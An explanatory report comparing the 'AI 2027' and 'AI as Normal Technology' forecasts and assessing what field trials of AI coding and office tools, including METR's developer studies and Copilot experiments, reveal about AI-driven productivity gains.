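# Field experiments on AI productivity as tests between fast-transformation and slow-diffusion views

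## The two views and how evidence bears on them

Field experiments on AI productivity measure how much faster or better people work with AI tools, either in their own jobs or on similar tasks. Researchers have run them on programmers, consultants, call-centre staff and others since the early 2020s. At first the results mattered mostly to managers and labour economists. Now they also serve as evidence in a larger dispute over whether AI will transform the world within about a decade or spread through the economy over several decades, as electricity did.

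The dispute took its present form in April 2025, when two texts came out within two weeks of each other. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) present the fast-transformation view in *AI 2027*. They expect AI to automate AI research and then to change the world radically. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who also think AI will have lasting effects, present the slow-diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect human and organisational change to determine the pace of AI's effects.

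### The fast-transformation view

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. OpenBrain wants its models, above all, to be good at speeding up AI research. Each model helps build the next, which then helps more, in a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes the endpoint of this loop as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point.

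"AI 2027" measures the loop with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5, its figure for early 2026, means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the scenario credits with about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, or "compute", and AI does not speed up that half in the story. So when the multiplier reaches 10, total progress is only about five times as fast as normal.

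The figures rise steeply after early 2026. The dates below come from the full AI 2027 scenario, and the multipliers come from the team's accompanying summary.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
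| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

AI 2027 claims that research speeds up much less than coding does. At the superhuman-coder stage, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times human speed, but this makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. The gain is limited by bottlenecks, which are steps that AI does not speed up. The main bottleneck is the compute that experiments need.

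Sceptics think bottlenecks will slow progress more than that. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, describes the exchange in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The sceptics argue that if research needs ever more chips, and chips need factories, then AI will improve a little, automate a little more of the economy, and improve a little more, in a process that takes decades. *AI 2027* answers that cleverer researchers get more out of the chips they have. The sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take chips. The two sides disagree about how much extra research labour speeds up progress when compute stays fixed, which a trial that times programmers on their tasks does not measure.

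The dates in *AI 2027* are less firm than its title suggests. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, but their median dates were later and have moved since. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue with. If March 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, that detail will be wrong, but the mechanism may still be right.

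### The slow-diffusion view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote "AI as Normal Technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their use of "normal" is odd because it includes technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's economic and social effects to be transformative too, and to unfold "on the timescale of decades". They describe this as the median outcome but don't give probabilities.

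The argument rests on four successive stages, each with its own speed limit. *AI as Normal Technology* defines *invention* as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* as the development of products that people and firms can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use such a product. *Diffusion* is everything that then has to change around the product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both authors checked in draft, lists these things as processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. For example, developing a model that passes the bar exam is invention, while diffusion includes a law firm rebuilding its workflow and fees around the model with the regulator's approval.

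Electricity is the model case of slow diffusion. Early factory owners who electrified often replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor, kept the old layout, and gained little. The large gains came after engineers gave machines their own motors and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which took decades. Steam was no quicker to raise productivity. A 2025 article in an IMF magazine cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that British productivity gained from steam only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were such a small share of the economy.

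On this view, the stages also feed back on one another, so slow deployment can slow AI progress itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took two decades because developers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before they could build on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work is more like driving than chess. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay: developers must wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system learns.

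The slow-diffusion view does not require AI models to stop improving, though readers often think it does. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that people had become more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, and called this a mistake. They wrote that a weak model does not support the view and that a breakthrough would not count against it.

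The *AI 2027* team answered in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think the boldest adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious ones, such as hospitals buying tools to predict sepsis. Meanwhile, individual doctors had started typing treatment plans into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The team also argues that self-driving cars took twenty years because current AI wastes data, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and that this can improve. The reply works well against arguments based on hospital purchasing but less well against those based on factories or drug trials. The team grants that industrial uses face higher barriers, though they expect AI to help overcome them.

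### What both sides agreed in November 2025

Seven months after the two texts appeared, five of their authors published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and wrote the first draft. Most of the essay depends on the term *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They use it, or the shorthand "humans in the cloud", for AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything humans do, only faster and cheaper.

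All five agree that before strong AGI, AI behaves broadly as a normal technology. When it automates a task, the people who did it move to another. When it automates part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up "but not dramatically so". Industries hand tasks over slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build workflows around them. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, particularly if the last stretch is long.

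Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, and that their framework would then have failed or lost its use. They do not expect it, because they think a laboratory cannot produce strong AGI by scaling up language models. In their view, strong AGI depends on the environment as much as on the system and would need a long feedback loop with the real world. *AI 2027* considers it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within the decade.

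The two sides hardly differ about the next few years. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark (a standard test for AI) that the leading companies cited in their 2025 technical reports. They disagree about what that would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a perfect score on a set of software problems is little evidence that AI could replace a software engineer, whereas the *AI 2027* team takes some of the benchmarks as real evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Neither side would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. Both also expected that in early 2029 the world would "probably still look basically like it does today", with people still employed to do most things. The *AI 2027* team agreed with that last forecast "only barely", because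 it puts strong AGI later than their own scenario does.

This makes it hard to test the views against each other. A workshop in July 2025 had already looked for strong near-term disagreements and found none.

### The restatement of November 2026

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the slow-diffusion view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and set out the organisation's worldview in four theses. The first two are that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology, and that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how quickly it transforms society. The other two are that institutions are a source of stability and also need serious reform, and that society needs many defences against AI's risks, with resilience the most neglected of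 them.

Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the bottlenecks seriously. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, clinical trials would still take years even if AI sped up drug discovery. The first group overlooks the trials, and the second points to them without asking whether they could change. Kapoor and his co-authors want to know whether drug testing itself could go faster.

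The core of the view is still that bottlenecks downstream of capability govern the pace, but its treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it and said it was not a crux for them. By late 2026 Kapoor and colleagues took it seriously enough to put measuring it first on their research agenda. They still doubt that it is near, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and its results on open-ended ones. None of the four theses contains a number of years. "Bottlenecked by human and organizational change" is therefore harder to test than the forecast of "decades", because it fits a fairly wide range of speeds and only a very quick transformation would contradict it.

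### Two channels

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is how quickly existing AI capabilities transform the economy. The second is how quickly those capabilities improve once AI reaches human level on key cognitive tasks.

Both views expect large change in the wider economy eventually, but they disagree about how fast it will come. The evidence on pace comes from trials with workers, surveys of adoption, wage records and national accounts. In AI research, they disagree about feedback. Each improvement in AI's research ability might bring the next one sooner, as in *AI 2027*, or the gains might keep meeting limits that a better model cannot remove by itself, such as scarce compute or the wait for data from real use.

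The two channels can diverge. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which AI companies make very fast progress internally while the wider economy barely changes. Authors who hold the fast-transformation view come close to expecting this. The AI Futures Project says its case depends mostly on adoption by the AI labs themselves, the government and the military. The labs face little regulation and know their own tools better than anyone. Even a solid finding that insurance companies are slow to adopt AI is therefore very weak evidence against this view.

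Observing AI labs does not necessarily settle the dispute either, because both views predict a steady rise in the share of code that AI writes. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual rise in AI's share of AI development, with no single moment of takeoff. The *AI 2027* team replied that they also expect no jump, but a smooth curve that gets very steep. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate as the easy discoveries run out. Research output per month and per unit of compute would separate the views, but most of that data is held inside the companies.

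Programming belongs to both channels, which partly explains why trials with programmers have drawn so much attention. Software is a large industry, and writing code is also a big part of AI researchers' work. One trial can therefore seem like evidence about either channel, though it is only a rough proxy for research.

### Randomized trials and likelihood ratios

A randomized trial is an experiment in which chance decides which tasks, workers or firms get AI. If a company instead compared its programmers who use AI with those who do not, the users might be younger, keener or on easier projects, and any of these could explain the difference in output. Random assignment evens out such traits between the two groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The trial therefore estimates the effect of AI on the people studied, for the work they did and with the tools available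 that year.

That makes a trial good evidence about AI tools, but not necessarily about the future. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* match each stage of the chain with a kind of measurement: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the long adaptation that follows. (Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done, so 1.2x means 20% more in the same time.) A productivity trial belongs to the second stage. It can show that a product helps the people who use it, but not whether their employer will ever reorganise around it.

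The likelihood ratio puts a number on how well a result separates two views. It is the probability of the result if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if fast transformation is right) ÷ P(result, if slow diffusion is right)

A reader updates by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio. In an invented example, a trial finds an uplift of 1.2x among office workers, and the reader judges that this result had a 30% chance on the fast-transformation view and a 25% chance on the slow-diffusion view. The ratio is 30/25, or 1.2, so a reader who began at even odds ends at 1.2 to 1, or about 55% for fast transformation. If an AI company instead showed, by a sound measure, that AI had quadrupled its algorithmic progress for a full year, and this had a 40% chance on the fast-transformation view and a 5% chance on the slow-diffusion view,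 the ratio would be 8 and the same reader would go from 50% to 89%.

The formula does not directly include the trial's size or how carefully it was run. A bigger trial measures the uplift more precisely, but if both views made that uplift about equally likely, the extra precision does not help decide between them. The joint essay of 2025 in effect states that the two views make most things about equally likely until strong AGI is close. Modest gains on tasks, patchy adoption and little movement in national statistics fit both a world that is years away from strong AGI and one that will never reach it by this route.

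Weak evidence can add up in principle. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together give a ratio of about 6. But productivity trials are seldom independent in the way this requires, because many test similar tools on similar tasks. If one trial provides little evidence about AI research because it only times short coding jobs, nine more like it have the same limitation.

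### When a view absorbs a result

A view absorbs a result when its holders can accept the result without losing confidence in any of the view's defining claims. The best-known example is the 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. Proponents of slow diffusion can treat the result as an example of the familiar gap between a capable model and a useful product, while proponents of fast transformation can point out that the tools were early and have improved since.

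Both sides can also read national statistics as support for their view. Some economists expect productivity to follow a "J-curve" after a major invention, in which firms first spend years on training and reorganisation that yield no measured output, and the gains arrive later. Sarma and colleagues point out that an absence of gains today is then equally consistent with slow integration and with the early part of a steep rise. People who expect rapid change can cite electricity as readily as those who do not. Some also argue that today's figures are no guide to the period after AGI, when AI could remove the obstacles to its own use.

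Explaining a result this way is honest if the view left room for that result beforehand. But someone who expects some trials to find that AI slows people down and others to find that it speeds them up cannot count the speedups as support. An explanation thought up after the result is worth more if it can be checked. For example, if the tools were too old, researchers can repeat the trial with newer ones and should get a different result.

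A result can also weaken one version of a view more than another. The fast-transformation view includes predictions of a takeoff in 2027 and in 2034. Evidence in early 2027 that AI barely speeds up research at the leading labs would count against the 2027 prediction but hardly affect the 2034 one, so the view would survive with later dates.

Narayanan and Kapoor name two developments that would be harder to reconcile with their view. They say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed, and they grant in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. A trial of office software will not detect either development, because both would occur in AI research. A decade without automated AI research would seriously count against the fast-transformation view, but going by its proponents' 2025 forecast, that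 cannot be observed until about 2035.

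## What an AI productivity trial measures

A reported gain of 20% from AI can mean that people finished the same tasks sooner, that they finished more tasks in a week, or that their firm earned more money. The fast-transformation and slow-diffusion views make predictions about only some of these quantities. The quantity a trial measured depends on what the researchers randomized, what they recorded and what they calculated from those records.

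### Randomizing tasks, workers or firms

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomized tasks and found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. The trial was run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Each of 16 developers listed real jobs on their own software projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that job. Because every developer worked under both conditions, a fast developer could not tip the comparison by landing in one group, which made a small trial workable. But people who are allowed to use AI on only half their tasks are unlikely to reorganise their working week around it.

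Randomizing workers gives them more room to change their habits. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Over six months, the workers with Copilot spent less time on email, but their time in meetings hardly changed. One possible reason is that meetings took less effort, so people did more in them. Dillon and colleagues think a more likely reason is that a worker can change how she handles email on her own but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten meetings. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with the tool.

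A worker without AI may benefit from a teammate who has it, which shrinks the measured difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends randomizing whole groups where people affect one another's work. A Microsoft trial analysed in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) randomized 616 developers individually and another 1,130 by team.

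Only a trial that randomizes firms can show what happens when a whole company reorganizes, the step that matters most on the slow-diffusion view. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 start-ups, treated firms received information about how other firms had reorganized around AI, and they found 44% more uses for it. Such trials are hard to run because each firm counts as roughly one observation, however many people it employs.

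### Time, output and quality

Becker and colleagues recorded the time each developer took to finish a task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. They had fixed the tasks in advance, so a developer gained nothing by writing more code than a task needed. Cui and colleagues instead counted pull requests, bundles of code changes submitted for review. Company systems log these automatically for thousands of people, but the count can rise without any more work being done, for example if programmers split one job into two requests.

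Such counts can mislead badly. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but they took longer to finish. A count of lines would have shown a large gain. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) addressed this kind of objection in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, a non-randomized study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers. They tested whether pull requests had become smaller or shifted towards easier work, and concluded that neither explained the gain they found.

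Quality is harder to record. The 2025 trial relied on the projects' own strict reviewers to hold it roughly constant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a customer-service trial at Alibaba in which agents handled about 2.56 million chats but received only 0.39 million customer ratings, so customers' opinions of most chats are unknown. Measures also vary a lot between studies. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, judged it infeasible to pool their effects into one average.

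### Being offered AI and using it

Researchers can randomize who gets access to AI, but they usually can't make people use it. The simplest estimate, called the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. This effect is usually smaller than the effect of using the tool because, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes, people who never take up the offer dilute it. Comparing users with non-users would not solve this, because those groups are not randomly assigned.

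In the Copilot trial, workers who were offered the tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used it in at least half the weeks because of the offer saved 3.6 hours. They calculated the second figure by dividing the first by the rise in regular use that the offer caused, about 36 percentage points. The method assumes that the offer saved time only for people who became regular users. But over 90% of those offered Copilot tried it at least once, and if occasional users saved some time too, 3.6 hours is too high.

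The headline result of Cui and colleagues, 26% more pull requests, is the effect on developers who used AI. The +19% in the 2025 trial is the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers used none in 16.4% of the AI-allowed screen recordings that the researchers checked. Developers also used AI in about 6% of the recordings where it was forbidden.

A firm that buys AI licences for all its staff gets the effect of offering the tool. The effect of using the tool shows what it can do for a willing user. The slow-diffusion view predicts a gap between these two effects.

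### From a time change to an uplift

Becker and colleagues define the time change as

time change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The raw figure in their trial was +34%. By chance, though, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder, going by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI is allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

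Here β is the effect of allowing AI on a task of given difficulty, and the time change is e^β − 1, which came to +19%. To turn a time change into an uplift, divide 1 by the new time as a share of the old:

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 + time change)

The table converts this result and the two METR (2026) reported from a repeat trial in late 2025. Developers withheld some tasks from the repeat trial, so its results probably understate the gain.

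| Developers | Time change (confidence interval) | Uplift (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Late 2025, new recruits | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |
| Late 2025, returning from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |

Both intervals for late 2025 include 1x (no effect). When gains are large, a small further cut in time produces a large increase in uplift. A time change of −50% is an uplift of 2x, −80% is 5x, and −90% is 10x.

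### Three measures of uplift

A time change always refers to some list of tasks, and people who know they have AI draw up a different list. In May 2026 METR published a note that separates three measures of uplift for this reason. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster AI makes the tasks a person did before it was available. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer the tasks they do now would take without it. *Uplift in value* is how much more valuable their work has become, after they have rearranged their time. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the formulas:

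uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

uplift in value = u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀)

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

For each kind of task, t₀ and t₁ are the times it takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ are how many the person completes before and after AI arrives. The sums run over all kinds of task, and u is the value of the whole list.

METR's example is a software engineer who works an eight-hour day. Without AI, a document and a pull request take an hour each, and the engineer completes four of both. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of task, and so now completes four documents and eight pull requests. The original eight tasks took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new set of twelve tasks takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken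 12 without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.

The uplift in value must lie between the two. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, about 5.3 documents and 5.3 pull requests. They chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so the new day must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Without AI, the engineer had time for two-thirds of the new list but chose four of each, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR supposes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

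Economists make the same argument about the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. Pricing last year's shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) misses what shoppers gain by switching to goods that became cheaper. Pricing this year's basket (a Paasche index) overstates that gain, because shoppers would not have bought this basket at the old prices. The economist Alexander Konüs showed in the 1920s that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two.

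The proof assumes that the engineer chooses tasks to make the day's work as valuable as possible, that the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each task, and that doing a third more of every task is worth a third more. The assumption that the engineer knows the speedup is the doubtful one. After the 2025 trial, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. People who are that wrong may move towards tasks that AI slows down, and METR accepts that this could reverse the order of the measures.

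The measures diverge as AI gets better at one kind of task. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. An engineer who used to complete four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day now completes four of each. The old day's work took 8 hours and would take 4.8 with AI, an uplift of 67%. The new day's work takes 8 hours but would have taken 24 without AI, an uplift of 200%. Value rises by 124%.

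### Tasks that AI has made cheap

The widest gaps come from tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", after a buyer who gets a Cadillac because it now costs no more than a Toyota. One of the formal note's authors had built almost no personal apps until an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken him months before, so his uplift on new tasks is enormous. But he hadn't bothered to build them before, which suggests they were not worth much to him.

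A few tasks with very large speedups can dominate an average. In a survey report, METR (2026) imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up any other work, the speed uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, though the academic's research may barely benefit.

The value of a speedup depends on how easily more of the faster task can substitute for the slower ones. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) considers a fivefold speedup on tasks that used to take 10% of a person's time. If the person needs every task in fixed proportions, output rises by only 8.7%, because the other 90% of the work is no faster. Output rises by 17.5% if they keep dividing their time as before, and by 40% if the tasks replace one another fairly easily. In the fixed-proportions case,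 even an infinite speedup would add only 11%.

### Which studies and forecasts concern which measure

| What researchers do | Example | Nearest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a list of tasks, then time them with and without AI | Becker and colleagues | Old tasks, if AI has not yet influenced the list |
| Count one kind of output | Cui and colleagues | None of the three |
| Ask people how long their current work would take without AI | Speed question in METR's survey | New tasks |
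| Record a business's revenue and profit | *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a trial in Kenya | Value |

Counting output can show a larger gain than any of the three measures. In METR's first example, the number of pull requests doubles, but the value of the engineer's day rises by only 41%. Estimates from chat transcripts have a related problem because they are based on tasks that people chose to bring to an AI. What timed trials measure also changes as people get used to AI. METR thinks the developers in its 2025 trials chose tasks partly with AI in mind, which puts the results somewhere between old-task and new-task uplift.

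The AI R&D progress multiplier in *AI 2027* is an uplift in the value of a whole company's algorithmic progress. METR considers an individual's uplift in value a better proxy for progress in AI research than time saved, but still imperfect, because it leaves out changes in how the company is organised and research that AI does by itself. The slow-diffusion view's main predictions are also about value, in firms and whole economies after they reorganise. Uplift on old tasks is closer to the small gain factory owners got from electricity before they changed their factories' layout.

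In early 2026, 349 technical workers surveyed by METR reported a median speed gain of 3x, while their median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. These answers may well be too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the overestimates in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. But the gap between speed and value is what one would expect if people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped.

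The same gap could arise inside an AI company. In a July 2026 note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggested that AI might speed up the writing of some low-stakes code more than 20-fold, but that this code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If it is worth 10% as much, and both kinds took equally long to write before AI, a 20-fold speedup would make an hour of low-stakes coding with AI worth twice as much as an hour of normal coding without it.

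## Trials with programmers at companies

The first experiments timed programmers on set tasks. In 2023 Sida Peng and three co-authors had programmers write a web server in JavaScript to test GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as the programmer typed. Programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time, as aleximas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, so they worked about 2.3 times as fast. Copilot should do well on such a task because it was trained on public code, which includes many small web servers.

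Google's 2024 internal trial, by Elise Paradis and colleagues, covered several AI features, including code completion and a tool that turns plain-language instructions into code. According to aleximas, developers with these features spent 21% less time per task, a speedup of about 1.27x. Neither experiment shows how much more a programmer gets done in a working week, which also includes meetings, design and reviewing other people's code.

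### Three field experiments with Copilot

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each ran an experiment on their own staff in 2022 and 2023 to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot. Cui and colleagues analysed the data afterwards, using the number of pull requests per developer per week as the outcome. The last row of the table gives the effect on developers who used Copilot, with a 95% interval calculated from the standard errors.

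| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Sept 2022 to April 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Access | Random half | Random 61% | Everyone, team by team in random order |
| Encouragement | Emails | Email, training, nudges from managers | None |
| Weekly pull requests before the trial (control group) | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
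| Effect of using Copilot | +27% (+2% to +53%) | +18% (−19% to +55%) | +54% (−30% to +138%) |

Cui and colleagues averaged the three results, weighting each by 1 ÷ (standard error)² so that noisier estimates count for less. The average is +26%, with an interval of about +6% to +46%. This estimate is less solid than one might expect from a sample of 4,867 developers. Microsoft's result gets about 64% of the weight, while the manufacturer's gets 6%, even though it had most of the developers, because all its teams had access within about six weeks. The estimated gain at Microsoft is roughly one extra pull request a month.

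Slow take-up weakened the Microsoft experiment. Two weeks after the first email, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot had signed up. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company gave the control group access too, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed greatly for only a short time. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks when use differed most. Without that weighting, the average effect across the three firms is +19%, and its confidence interval includes zero. At Microsoft and Accenture together, the estimated effect of being offered Copilot was +4.7%, which is also compatible with no effect. In all three firms, 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool, even though it worked inside the software they already used.

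The firms also differed in several ways, and three results are too few to separate the effects of those differences. Accenture's programmers mostly change clients' live systems, so each pull request passes several checks and they submit few of them. Their managers urged them to use Copilot, whereas Microsoft's developers got an email they could ignore. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and its records of who used the tool were incomplete. Including it lowers the overall average to 21%.

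Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without random assignment, by comparing the change in output among developers who adopted Copilot with the change among those who had not. This method gave +8% at Microsoft, compared with +27% in the experiment, and +53% at Accenture, compared with +18%. Chance could explain much of the gap, since the experimental estimates are noisy. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about studies that have only the non-random comparison, including the main company studies of newer tools discussed below.

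### Coding agents

The three field experiments tested autocomplete. A coding agent does more: given an instruction, it edits files and runs commands largely by itself.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They used the output of engineers who never used either agent to predict how many pull requests engineers who used one in the second week of January 2026 would have merged (had accepted into the product) without it. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect, so the adopters' output was probably not already growing faster than other engineers'. But engineers who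 tried an agent early may also have had more coding to do that winter.

The 24% is close to the 26% from the autocomplete experiments, but Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete and chat, so any gain from agents came on top of those. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they found a larger gain from Copilot CLI (25%) than from Claude Code (11%). They suggest that engineers used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suits Microsoft's systems better.

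*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain among 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to merge twice as many pull requests within a year, and the firm put no limit on spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

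AI use may not account for all of that rise. Developers gained about 1.5x compared with colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed. The rest of the rise reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show whether it came from AI. The 1.5x estimate itself depends on assumptions, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated, so a trial lasting a few weeks would catch only a small part of it. But output may appear to rise with accumulated use simply because productive developers use AI more. The gain was small and not statistically significant in the firm's older code, which is consistent with the slowdown that METR's 2025 trial found on mature projects.

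It is less clear whether better models add to these gains. He and colleagues found that AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three major model releases, but only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) relies on an event closer to random assignment. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export-control directive cut every customer off from Anthropic's Fable 5. The best model still available scored 10.8 points lower on a coding benchmark. The study compares the share of pull requests accepted before, during and after the cut-off for Fable 5 users and for developers who never used it. It concludes that the higher-scoring model did not help developers get more work done. However, the share accepted could stay flat even if the model helped, because developers might use it to attempt harder changes.

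### What a count of pull requests misses

Pull requests vary in size. At the firm with the doubling target, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests may even have understated how much code they added, though longer code is not necessarily more useful.

Quality is harder to measure with such data. In Microsoft's autocomplete experiment, reviewers approved a larger share of the code they looked at. At Accenture, however, the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers there may have accepted Copilot's suggestions and then compiled the program to test them.

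The count also leaves out the reviewer's time. He and colleagues found that pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI bots did the reviewing that people no longer did. Less checking raises the count, because code that nobody examines closely gets merged sooner.

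Bug fixes can also raise the count. When AI introduces a bug and a developer later fixes it, the firm records two pull requests. Fixes at the same firm rose 2.6x, compared with 1.8x for pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though these data would not capture bugs that take a year to surface.

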